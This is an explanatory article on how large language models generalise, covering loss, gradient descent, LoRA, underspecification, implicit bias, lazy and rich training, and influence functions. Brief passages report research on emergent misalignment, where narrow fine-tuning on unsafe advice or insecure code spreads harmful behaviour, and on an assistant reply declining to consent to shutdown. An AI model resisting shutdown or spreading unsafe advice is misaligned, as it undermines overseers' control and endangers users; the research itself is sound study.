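# Why large language models generalise as they do: pretraining, implicit bias and tracing behaviour to training data

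## How a language model is trained, and why its data do not settle its behaviour

In machine learning, generalisation means how a trained model behaves on inputs that were not in its training data. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that covers nearly everything they do, since users seldom type a sentence that was in the training data. Developers choose the training examples but have much less control over how the model extends them to new cases, and the results can surprise them. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice may also give dangerous advice about home repairs. Two lines of research address why this happens. One studies which outcome a training procedure favours when the data are consistent with several, and the other tries to trace a model's behaviour back to the texts it learned from.

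### Weights, loss and the stages of training

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. In its running example, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Strictly, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce text, it picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and predicts again. It answers questions the same way, because an answer is a likely continuation of a question.

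A neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, computes the probabilities. What it computes depends on its weights, a huge collection of adjustable numbers (also called "parameters", though strictly that term includes a few other adjustable numbers). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them, and the largest models have trillions. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them.

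Training needs a measure of how bad a prediction was. Language models use the cross-entropy loss, which for a single prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −log p(correct token)

In the example above, the loss is −log 0.44, or about 0.82 with natural logarithms, if the next word is "all", and about 2.53 if it is "that". The loss is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training reduces the average loss over many tokens.

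It helps to picture every possible setting of the weights as a point in a landscape whose height is the loss, as *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) does. Gradient descent, the method behind nearly all modern training, works out the slope of the landscape at the current point and takes a small step downhill:

new weights = old weights − η × slope of the loss

The slope is a list with one entry per weight, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The computer then draws another batch of text and repeats the update. The rule raises the probability of the tokens in the training text. It contains no term for politeness, honesty or anything else the developer may want, so any other change in the model is a by-product.

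Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, mostly from the web, and predicting text at that scale requires a good deal of knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin note that a model must learn some arithmetic to complete "The square root of 4 is", and some literary history to name the author of *A Room of One's Own*. It may also learn the stereotype that professors are men. The resulting model is good at continuing documents but poor at following instructions. When a user asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it wrote another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

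Fine-tuning is any later training of a pretrained model on a smaller set of examples or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the examples are prompts paired with answers, and the model learns to reproduce the answers. The loss is the same cross-entropy as before, but computed only on the answer tokens. Commercial models usually also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training updates its weights according to how those answers score. All fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so its effects depend partly on pretraining.

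Changing all the weights of a large model is expensive. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method that has become standard. The weights of a network sit in large tables, or matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W₀ and trains only an addition to it:

W = W₀ + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix with r columns, and A is a short, wide one with r rows, where r is the rank. For a 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, a size used in GPT-3, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 2 adjusts 49,152. B starts at zero, so the product BA is also zero and the model begins fine-tuning exactly as pretraining left it. In *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets, provided that the experimenters did not apply it only to the attention layers,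 the parts of the network that pass information between tokens. It did worse than full fine-tuning when the data exceeded the capacity of the added matrices, and in some settings also when each training step used a large batch of examples.

A model's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations differ for every text. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at a given layer and token, its internal representation of the text so far. Researchers look among the activations for features, which are properties of the input that the model represents and can use. A feature often corresponds to a direction, so that moving an activation along it makes the property stronger. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found such a direction for unsafe advice. They took a model that they had fine-tuned to give unsafe advice, averaged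 its activations over unsafe answers to medical questions, and subtracted the average over safe answers to the same questions. Then they added the resulting vector to the activations of the original model, without changing its weights. The original model began to give unsafe advice too, most often when they added the vector in the middle layers.

### One dataset, many models

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on three thousand cooking questions, each with a courteous answer, and the model fits them well. What has it learned?

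A model trained on polite answers to cooking questions may become polite only about cooking, or it may become polite in general. The courtesies also make the answers in the dataset longer than the model's old ones, so perhaps only the length carries over to other topics. All three versions of the model can assign the same probability to any given answer in the dataset, and they can also give similar answers to new cooking questions. They differ on other topics. When a user asks about income tax, the first version answers as it did before training, the second thanks the user for asking, and the third writes four paragraphs without any courtesies.

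The developer could add some curt answers about tax, which would count against general politeness, and some short polite answers, which would count against verbosity. But a model that is polite about everything except tax would also fit the enlarged data, as would many others. Ruling out every alternative would take examples of every kind of case that matters, which would leave no generalisation to explain.

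This situation is usually called *underspecification*. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) applies the term to any training set-up in which many distinct solutions, such as different settings of the weights, do equally well on held-out data, even when the training data and the design of the model are fixed. Held-out data are examples from the same source as the training data that the developer keeps back from training. A test on fresh cooking questions, the ordinary safeguard against a model that has merely memorised its examples, therefore does not distinguish between these solutions.

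Size makes the problem worse. A model is overparameterised when it has enough adjustable weights that many different settings fit the training data equally well. A model with billions of weights and a few thousand fine-tuning examples is a clear case. But the number of weights alone does not show that the data leave behaviour unsettled, since two different settings can compute exactly the same outputs. Some of the settings with low loss must also behave differently on other inputs. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that some do, because networks can match on the training set while computing their answers in essentially different ways.

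A simple experiment with a real model shows the ambiguity. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 on 200 arithmetic problems, each with two inputs and one answer. The inputs 8 and 12, for example, give 10. Three rules fit every problem in the set: adding two to the first number, subtracting two from the second, and averaging the two numbers. For the inputs 17 and 5, however, adding gives 19, subtracting gives 3 and averaging gives 11. On test questions like this, the fine-tuned model's answers matched the adding rule 65.3% of the time and the subtracting rule 34.7%. These shares total 100%, so none of its answers matched the averaging rule, even though that rule fits the training data perfectly.

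Nothing in the 200 sums favours adding over subtracting, so the preference must have come from somewhere else. It is also unclear what the model preferred, because Gao and colleagues wrote the first number in Chinese numerals and the second in English words. A preference for the first number would produce the same scores as a preference for the Chinese one. They then changed the training objective to reward the right answer when it followed a sentence pointing to the intended number, and to penalise it when it followed a sentence pointing to the other. Trained on the same kind of ambiguous sums, the model now followed whichever rule they had chosen on more than 96% of the tests, even though the test questions contained no such sentence, so it had been capable of learning either rule.

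How a model generalises after fine-tuning also depends on the pretrained model. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models on the same artificial text, which consisted of statements about geometric relations between 5,175 cities. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. Their final pretraining losses all lay within 5% of one another. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model to work out the angle between two lines that join pairs of cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside. On new questions of that kind, the median model scored 0.89. On questions that mixed the two regions, scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and models that failed had fitted the fine-tuning task as well as models that did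 better. A small number of models account for much of this spread, since 216 of the 278 showed no real generalisation and only 15 reached 0.30. The models were also tiny and their data artificial, but they generalised differently despite being trained on the same data with the same method.

There are signs of the same thing in ordinary language. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports the results of fine-tuning checkpoints, copies of one model saved at different points in its pretraining, on computer programs with security holes. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Some checkpoints became more misaligned, while others became slightly safer than before. The result also depends on which part of the network is trained. Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on unsafe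 medical advice and measured how far the unsafe advice spread to topics such as cooking and DIY. It spread less when they trained three of the last layers than when they trained three of the first, even when the models compared had learned to give unsafe medical advice equally often. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structures, so models that score similarly on a task are not necessarily similar.

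### Selection and attribution

Someone who asks why the cooking model thanked a user for a question about tax could mean either of two things.

They might be asking why training did not stop at the narrow solution, which fitted the data just as well. This is a question about selection, or why training produced this model rather than another that the same data would have allowed. Inductive bias is the general term for whatever makes a learner favour one solution over others that fit equally well.

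Or they might be asking which of the training texts are responsible. This is the question of training data attribution, and answering it means comparing the model with one trained on different data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, asked how the model's behaviour would change if a given sequence were added to the training set. Retraining a large model once for each sequence is infeasible, so they estimated the answer with influence functions, formulas that approximate the effect of giving one example more or less weight.

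Answering one question can leave the other unanswered. In the cooking case, a perfect attribution might show that each of the three thousand answers contributed a little to the polite reply about tax. But those answers are also compatible with a model that is polite only about cooking, so the attribution would not explain why the politeness extends to other topics. Conversely, a proof that training favours broad solutions would not establish whether the particular phrases came from the cooking answers or from customer-service letters in the pretraining text. The gap is especially clear in Yang and Park's 278 models, which all learned from the same data. No difference in their training examples can explain why one scored 0.07 and another 0.50.

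Attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to its training data, can supply evidence about which solution the model has arrived at. Grosse and colleagues examined a reply in which an AI assistant declined to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential pretraining passages only shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For one with 52 billion weights, they included a science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. The smaller model seems to have generalised from the wording and the larger one from the theme. This evidence is only suggestive, because the search covered a fraction of the pretraining text, and the reply came from a fine-tuned assistant while the calculation used pretrained models.

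Understanding how models generalise also helps trace behaviour to training data, which is less obvious than the reverse but probably more important. Estimating an example's influence requires knowing what the model would have learned without it. Removing one of the 3,000 polite cooking answers changes little because the other 2,999 teach much the same thing, whereas removing all of them also removes the politeness. An example's influence therefore depends on the rest of the data and on how training generalises from it. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled test of influence functions on small models, found that such interactions played a considerable part even in behaviours chosen because they plausibly depended on specific examples. Influence estimates are also sensitive to the randomness of training, and the study used a single seed. A score linking an output to a training example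 thus depends partly on the example and partly on the training run, including its initial weights.

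## How training chooses among solutions that fit the data equally well

Statisticians long treated a perfect fit to the training data as a warning sign. They worried about capacity, which is how flexibly a family of models can fit arbitrary labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains the classical theory, which guarantees that a model's error on the training examples is probably close to its error on new examples from the same source, provided that the family's capacity is low enough for the amount of data. The theory gives no such guarantee for a family that can fit pure noise.

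Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that successful networks can fit random labels. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships, and replaced every label with a random one. A network with 1.6 million weights still reproduced all 50,000 labels, but it classified only 9.78% of test images correctly, about as many as guessing would. The same network also fitted the true labels perfectly when trained on them, and it then scored 85.75% on the test images, even without regularisation (measures that limit a model's complexity).

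Both runs used the same network and training method, so capacity alone cannot explain why one of them generalised. A network this flexible could presumably also have fitted the true training labels while labelling the test images at random, but training did not produce that solution.

### The shortest solution

Zhang and colleagues looked for a clue in linear regression, where the outcome of training is easy to work out. Take a model with two weights that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a single training example with input (1, 2) and target 5. The model fits perfectly whenever

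w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

and infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this. With the squared error as the loss, the slope is

2(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) × (1, 2)

which is always a multiple of the input (1, 2). Gradient descent from (0, 0) can therefore move only along the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2). With a learning rate of 0.05 it goes to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), and it closes in on (1, 2), the one point on that line that fits the example.

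That point is also the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, √(w₁² + w₂²), the straight-line distance from zero. Every other solution is (1, 2) plus some multiple of (2, −1), and since the two directions are at right angles, adding that multiple always increases the length. The same argument holds for any number of weights. Each update adds multiples of the training inputs, so the final weights are a combination of those inputs, and the shortest solution is the only one of that form. This preference for short weights is an implicit bias because it comes from the training procedure and its starting point, not from the loss.

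A different learner might find the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. That solution is (0, 2.5), with a sum of 2.5, compared with 3 for (1, 2). It is sparse, meaning that some of its weights are zero, and it ignores the first input. Both solutions fit the training example exactly, but for the new input (1, 0), the weights (1, 2) predict 1 and the weights (0, 2.5) predict 0.

The solution also depends on the starting point. If gradient descent starts at (3, 0), it ends at (3.4, 0.8), and the model predicts 3.4 for the same new input. Gradient descent here finds the solution nearest to where it started. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so those weights can affect which solution it reaches.

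A solution with a smaller norm does not always have a lower test error. When Zhang and colleagues preprocessed images of handwritten digits before fitting them in this way, the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390, while the test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%. They concluded that the norm explains only a small part of generalisation.

### Lazy and rich training

The same procedure can also find the sparse solution if the weights enter the model differently. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, replaced each weight with a difference of two squares, wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², and started every u and v at the same value α. The model can still compute the same functions, but the slope for each u is now proportional to u itself, so a number that has already grown will grow faster.

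For the example above, their result (for very small learning rates) gives

wᵢ = 2α² sinh(c·xᵢ)

where c takes whatever value makes the model fit. The function sinh is almost a straight line near zero and grows exponentially further out. If α is large, c is small, and the weights come out in proportion to the input, as in ordinary regression. If α is small, c must be large, and the weight on the bigger input outgrows the other.

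| Starting value α | Learned weights | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 1.00 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 0.92 |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) | 0.02 |

The top of the table is an example of the lazy regime. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) defines lazy training as the case in which a model behaves like its linear approximation around the initial weights. In a deep network, the features then stay roughly as they were at random initialisation, and the network acts like a kernel method, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. In the rich regime, at the bottom of the table, the features change to suit the task, and the solutions tend to be sparse.

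Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* that in networks built from ReLUs, a standard type of unit, one component of the learning dynamics is identical to that of this simple model. Woodworth and colleagues also found the transition in practice. They trained a network with 5,000 hidden units on handwritten digits, multiplying its usual starting weights by various factors. Every version fitted the training set perfectly. The test error was about 1.4% for factors up to 2 and about 2.4% for factors of 50 or more, which is roughly what a linear model on random features achieves. But training takes longer to move very small starting weights away from zero.

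Classification needs separate treatment because no finite weights bring the cross-entropy loss to zero. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers on data that a flat boundary can separate without error. They proved that the weights grow forever, but their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin boundary, the one that stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This happens because the loss on an example shrinks exponentially with its distance from the boundary multiplied by the size of the weights, so late in training only the closest examples still have much effect on the weights.

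The weights converge to their final direction very slowly. After t steps the loss falls roughly as 1/t, but the distance to that direction falls only as 1/log t, so the boundary can keep improving long after the loss has become negligible. The essay *Position* (2026) recounts how Lyu and Li later extended the result to a class of deep networks and saw margins keep growing in image classifiers.

Language models fit these assumptions only loosely. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam, which is widely used to train language models, has a different implicit bias from plain gradient descent. Ordinary text is also not separable, because the same words can continue in several ways. The theorem is more relevant to fine-tuning on a small set of fixed answers.

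### Simple, flat and low-rank solutions

For deep networks there is no general theorem of this kind, and researchers have proposed several broader descriptions of what training prefers.

The most popular explanation is that training favours simple functions. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that even untrained standard networks, with random weights, compute simple functions, so random weights that happen to fit the data will usually fit it in a simple way. But "simple" is hard to define. A common measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the function, but that length depends on the programming language. Counting parameters is also unreliable. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves sin(ax), which have one parameter but, as a family, unlimited capacity.

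An experiment on transformers, the type of network behind large language models, suggests that a preference for simplicity can also come from the training data. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) describes transformers trained to continue random sequences in which each symbol depends on the previous one, two or three symbols. Transformers trained on simple and complex sequences together preferred the simpler explanation, but those trained only on sequences with three-symbol dependence used three-symbol statistics even when one symbol was enough. This result concerns how a trained model processes its prompt, not how training determines the weights, but it is evidence against the idea that every transformer has a built-in preference for simplicity.

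A second proposal is that training favours flat minima, places in the loss landscape where the weights can shift a little without the loss rising much. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) defines sharpness, the opposite of flatness, as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss), which is the curvature in the most steeply curving direction. Flatness is plausibly linked to simplicity. *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (2025) proves that gradient descent on random batches favours solutions based on features that many examples share over solutions that memorise individual examples, because the shared-feature solutions are more stable minima. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a variant that seeks flat regions, strengthens the effect.

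*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that models of 20 to 150 million weights forgot up to 80% less after later training when they were pretrained with methods that favour flat minima. A short phase of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) on an existing model with about a billion weights cut its forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics. These results are good evidence that flat models keep their old abilities better, but weaker evidence about how they extend new ones.

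The main objection is that sharpness can change while the model's behaviour does not. Suppose a model predicts a·b·x and must output 1 for x = 1. The settings a = 1, b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 give the same prediction for every input, but with squared error the sharpness is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second. Conversely, models that behave differently can be equally sharp. In linear regression, as Zhang and colleagues point out, every perfect solution has the same curvature, so flatness cannot distinguish (1, 2) from (0, 2.5) even though they give different predictions. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) reports large experiments in which regularised models often ended in sharper minima, sometimes with better generalisation.

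The third proposal is that training produces low-rank matrices, or makes low-rank changes, when the data allow it. A matrix has low rank when all its rows are combinations of a few patterns. Woodworth and colleagues tested this on a ten-by-ten table in which every row was a multiple of a single row. They trained a product of two matrices to match 60 of the 100 entries. With small starting weights, the product also recovered the 40 missing entries, although any values there would have fitted the data. With large starting weights, the missing entries stayed where they had begun. Their proof covers only a special case that excludes this task. The success of LoRA does not settle whether training favours low rank in language models, because LoRA forces the weight change to have low rank, and full fine-tuning leaves weight matrices with a different structure.

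### Does the optimiser matter?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that most of the puzzle can be explained without giving a special role to the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. A learner needs only a flexible family of models and a soft preference for simpler ones, which favours them without ruling out the rest. His example is a 150th-degree polynomial with a penalty that increases with the power of x. The penalty leads it to fit a straight line to points that lie on one, but it still bends through every point when the data are pure noise. Zhang and colleagues' networks behaved the same way, so this behaviour is not peculiar to neural networks.

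Wilson also argues that an old kind of theorem covers these cases. In a simple form, for error rates between 0 and 1, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ

error on new data ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of independent training examples and K is the number of bits needed to describe the trained model, in a code chosen before seeing the data. Capacity does not appear. What counts is how far one can compress the model that training actually produced.

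Stored at 32 bits per weight, the 1.6-million-weight network takes about 53 million bits. With 50,000 examples, the square root is then about 19, which is useless as a limit because an error rate can't exceed 1. If the network compresses to 8,000 bits, the term drops to about 0.24. But a network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes almost certainly can't be compressed below 166,000 bits, the information in the labels, and at that size the term is still above 1. So the theorem gives no guarantee for a network that memorised the labels, though it can for one that found a pattern. Wilson cites a real bound of this type that limits the error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

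Wilson argues that almost any search method that reaches a low loss will find a flat, compressible solution, because such solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights than bad ones do, especially in larger networks. He cites Chiang and colleagues, who drew weights at random until a setting fit the data and got generalisation competitive with ordinary training. *Neural Redshift* attributes this to the design of the network, since the result disappears with an architecture built to have no bias towards simple functions.

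This is strong evidence that decent generalisation does not require gradient descent. The optimiser may still affect which decent solution training finds, and Wilson grants that optimisers have biases that can help. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that different optimisers follow different paths and can end in minima that behave differently.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that a compression bound is tight only if models that fit the data are short in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the data that the theorem does not supply. The objection seems right, though the bound is still valid. Measuring a small K certifies that a particular network will generalise, but it does not explain why training finds networks with a small K. Wilson calls it an open question why larger models seem to compress better.

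The bounds now cover language models. *Requential Coding* (2026) gives guarantees that improve with model size when training text stays fixed at two billion tokens, in line with the models' actual test loss. These guarantees apply to distilled models, which learned from another model's outputs, and not to models trained in the normal way. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes a similar limitation in earlier bounds, which hold for a compressed copy of the model but perhaps not for the original.

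Even a tight bound applies only to new examples from the same source as the training data. It would not limit how the polite cooking model answers a question about tax, and neither would a test on new cooking questions.

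## Why a fine-tuned model leans on what it learned in pretraining

Take the same regression problem, with one training example whose input is (1, 2) and whose target is 5. Suppose pretraining has left the model with the weights (4, 0), so it predicts 4 for the example. Gradient descent again goes to the nearest solution, which is now (4.2, 0.4). This model and one that started from (0, 0) both fit the training example perfectly, but for the new input (1, 0), this model predicts 4.2 and the other predicts 1.

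Fine-tuning here changes the pretrained model only as much as the training example requires. The prediction for (1, 0) rises from 4 to 4.2, while the prediction for (2, −1), which is at right angles to the training input, stays at 8. A model's pretraining prior is the preference for some solutions over others that it brings from pretraining into fine-tuning. In this model, the prior is a preference for staying close to the old weights.

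Fine-tuning starts from both the predictions and the internal features that a language model learned in pretraining. It can put those features, such as a representation of politeness, to new uses. Ordinary regression has no equivalent, because its features are just the inputs and training does not change them.

### Why old features are cheaper to use

Anguita and colleagues worked out what happens in diagonal linear networks, close relatives of the model with squared weights that Woodworth and colleagues studied. The network multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results, but each coefficient comes from two layers of weights:

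β = v⁺w⁺ − v⁻w⁻

The first-layer weights w set how strongly the network represents a feature, and the second-layer weights v set how it uses that feature in the output. Having two pairs lets the coefficient take either sign.

Pretraining on one task enlarges the weights of the features that the task needs. The researchers then set all the second-layer weights to the same value γ and make the two first-layer weights of each feature equal, so that the output is zero for every input. Fine-tuning on a second task therefore starts with no predictions carried over from the first, but the first-layer weights are still larger for the features used in pretraining.

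Anguita and colleagues proved that fine-tuning then finds, among all the coefficients that fit the new data exactly, the ones with the smallest total penalty. The penalty for giving a feature the coefficient z is

q(z) = (√k / 4) × [1 − √(1 + 4z²/k) + (2z/√k) × arcsinh(2z/√k)]

and k depends on the feature's history:

√k = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (b/c)²)) + γ²

Here b is the feature's coefficient after pretraining, and c is the overall scale of the weights at the start of pretraining. The number λ, between −1 and 1, compares the sizes of the layers at the start of pretraining and is positive if the first layer was larger. The penalty describes the implicit bias of gradient descent, and it falls as b grows.

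With c = 0.01, λ = 0 and γ = 0, a feature that pretraining did not use has √k = 0.04, and the penalty for giving it a coefficient of 1 is about 1.81. A feature that had a coefficient of 1 after pretraining has √k of about 2.02, and the penalty for the same coefficient is about 0.23, nearly eight times smaller.

This changes which solution of w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fine-tuning reaches. If pretraining used neither input, the formula gives the weights (0.16, 2.42), the same as the squared-weight model with α = 0.1. If pretraining gave the first input a coefficient of 1, fine-tuning reaches (3.82, 0.59). The prediction for (1, 0) is then 3.82 instead of 0.16, even though both networks output zero for every input when fine-tuning began.

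### Reusing features and choosing among them

Fine-tuning favours sparse solutions less strongly when the penalty for reusing pretrained features is small. Anguita and colleagues measure this with two exponents. The first describes how fast the penalty grows with the new coefficient. At 1, doubling the coefficient doubles the penalty, which favours solutions that use few features. At 2, doubling it quadruples the penalty, which favours solutions that use many. The second exponent describes how the penalty changes with the pretrained coefficient. At 0, the pretrained coefficient has no effect, and at −1, doubling it halves the penalty.

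They proved that the two exponents always add up to at least 1. Full reuse (−1) therefore requires an exponent of 2 for the new coefficient, which removes the preference for sparsity. A full preference for sparsity, in turn, rules out any effect of pretraining. For the old feature in the example above, the exponents are about 1.89 and −0.88, so it is close to the limit.

Different starting weights lead to four regimes, which combine lazy or rich training with dependence on pretraining or the lack of it.

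| Regime | Penalty | Settings that produce it | New task on which it did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | Sum of absolute values | λ near −1, γ near 0 | Uses none of the old features |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Sum of squares, each divided by the size of the old coefficient | c near 0, λ near 1 | Uses all of the old features |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Between the two above | Small c and γ, intermediate λ | Uses some of the old features and no others |
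| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Sum of squares | Very large c or γ | None of these three |

The effect of λ is the least obvious. If the first layer starts out much smaller than the second, it is still smaller after pretraining, and resetting the second layer removes most of what the network learned. The small weights that remain put fine-tuning in the rich regime. This helps if the new task needs only a few of the old features, because the network can drop the others. If the task needs all of them, it hurts, although the benefit of being able to revise the features can outweigh the harm when pretraining had too little data to learn them accurately. These error calculations use the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, but they agreed with simulations of networks with 5,000 inputs.

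The researchers also tested the idea on ResNet-18, an image-recognition network. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 classes in a set of small photographs and fine-tuned it to tell the other two apart. Shrinking the starting weights of the earlier layers improved accuracy on new images, although individual settings did not always rank consistently. Larger starting weights throughout the network reduced accuracy. After fine-tuning, the last layer's representation had fewer dimensions than before, and nearly all of them came from pretraining, as the theory predicts for the rich regime that depends on pretraining.

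In another test, they pretrained small transformers on modular arithmetic, where only the remainder after division counts, with the divisors 33, 145 and 194, then fine-tuned them on nine divisors. Smaller starting weights in the embedding, the layer that turns symbols into vectors, generally helped. New divisors that shared no prime factor with the old ones, such as 49, were noticeably harder than those that shared at least one, such as 55.

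These networks are very different from language models. The theory assumes squared error, features that do not interact and training until the error is zero. Developers who fine-tune a language model also do not normally reset its output to zero, and they can no longer choose the weights from which its pretraining started. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, had analysed a special case of the theory and proposed shrinking all the weights just before fine-tuning, which is at least possible with a pretrained model. This also improved accuracy in the ResNet.

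*Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) drops the reset, so fine-tuning starts from the old predictions as well as the old features. When the two layers are almost perfectly balanced, the penalty on a coefficient z is |z| for a new feature. For an old feature, it is zero if the coefficient keeps its sign and 2|z| if the sign reverses. In the running example, a network that starts with the coefficients (4, 0) ends at (5, 0), because the first coefficient can grow without penalty. A network that starts at (−4, 0) ends at (0, 2.5).

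Starting with the right features also saves data. Without noise, the number of examples that guarantees the right answer is, up to a constant factor and a small term for the chance of failure,

s + f + m ln d

where d is the number of inputs, s the number that matter, f the number of irrelevant ones that pretraining used, and m the number of relevant ones that it missed or gave the wrong sign. If 100 inputs out of a million matter, learning from scratch takes about 1,480 examples. If pretraining has already found 95 of them and nothing else, it takes about 170.

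But there is also no penalty for using old features that are irrelevant. With noisy data, the guarantee of Declèves and colleagues rules out new irrelevant features but not inherited ones. A fine-tuned model may therefore keep using something from pretraining that the new task does not need.

### Fine-tuning as a small correction

The diagonal networks are useful because one can solve them exactly. For real language models, the most developed theory treats fine-tuning as lazy training around the pretrained weights. The central quantity is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are from the point of view of training:

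K(x, x′) = (slope of the output at x) · (slope of the output at x′)

Each slope lists how much the model's output would change if each weight increased slightly. A training step on one input changes the output for another roughly in proportion to the kernel between them. In the regression example the slope is the input, so the kernel between (1, 2) and itself is 5, and the kernel between (1, 0) and (1, 2) is 1. Correcting the error of 1 on the training example (1, 2) therefore raises the prediction for (1, 0) by 1/5, from 4 to 4.2.

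The theory implies that the cooking model's politeness spreads to a question about tax to the extent that the slopes for the cooking and tax prompts point the same way. The pretrained weights determine those slopes, so how widely the model generalises from fine-tuning depends largely on pretraining.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether this describes real fine-tuning. For it to do so, the model's output must change almost linearly with its weights, and the slopes must stay about the same throughout. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. Eight tasks consistently met the paper's criteria. On one set of film reviews, with 16 examples per class, fine-tuning reached 89.0% accuracy and the kernel calculation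 reached 88.3%.

The kernel came closer to matching fine-tuning when a prompt turned the task into the kind of blank-filling used in pretraining, for example by adding "It was" and a blank for "great" or "terrible". On tasks where the gap was only 3 percentage points with such a prompt, it reached 16 without one. For sorting questions by type, the prompt was just a colon, and the kernel reached 56.0%, compared with 80.3% for fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues attribute this to how much the model has to change. If it can almost do the task already, a small correction is enough, and small corrections are close to linear.

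Their criteria were lenient. A task could pass even if the linear approximation recovered only half of the improvement from fine-tuning, which leaves a lot of room for features to change. More recent work supports a looser version of the theory. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning but keeps roughly the same direction, so training mostly amplifies features the model already had. Kowsher and Chen (2026), in *Where You Backpropagate Matters*, found that fine-tuning changed the weights of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model very little. They used the kernel theory to predict that the last tokens of a text carry the most useful training signal. Training through only the last 100 positions gave an average accuracy of 83.4% on five commonsense tests, against 83.1% with all positions. But they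 treat the theory as a guide to design, not an exact description, and small changes in weights do not prove that the model behaves linearly.

It is also possible to force fine-tuning to stay close to linear. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty to the loss for moving away from the pretrained weights:

loss + (λ/2) × (distance from the pretrained weights)²

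Here λ is the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the λ of the diagonal networks. They trained RoBERTa-base with LoRA to judge whether sentences are grammatical. With λ = 10, the weights ended 0.35 from their starting point instead of 0.96, and accuracy hardly changed, at 79.6% against 79.7%. With λ = 50, accuracy fell to 74.6%. Solutions near the pretrained model can evidently be as good as those further away, at least on a task like this.

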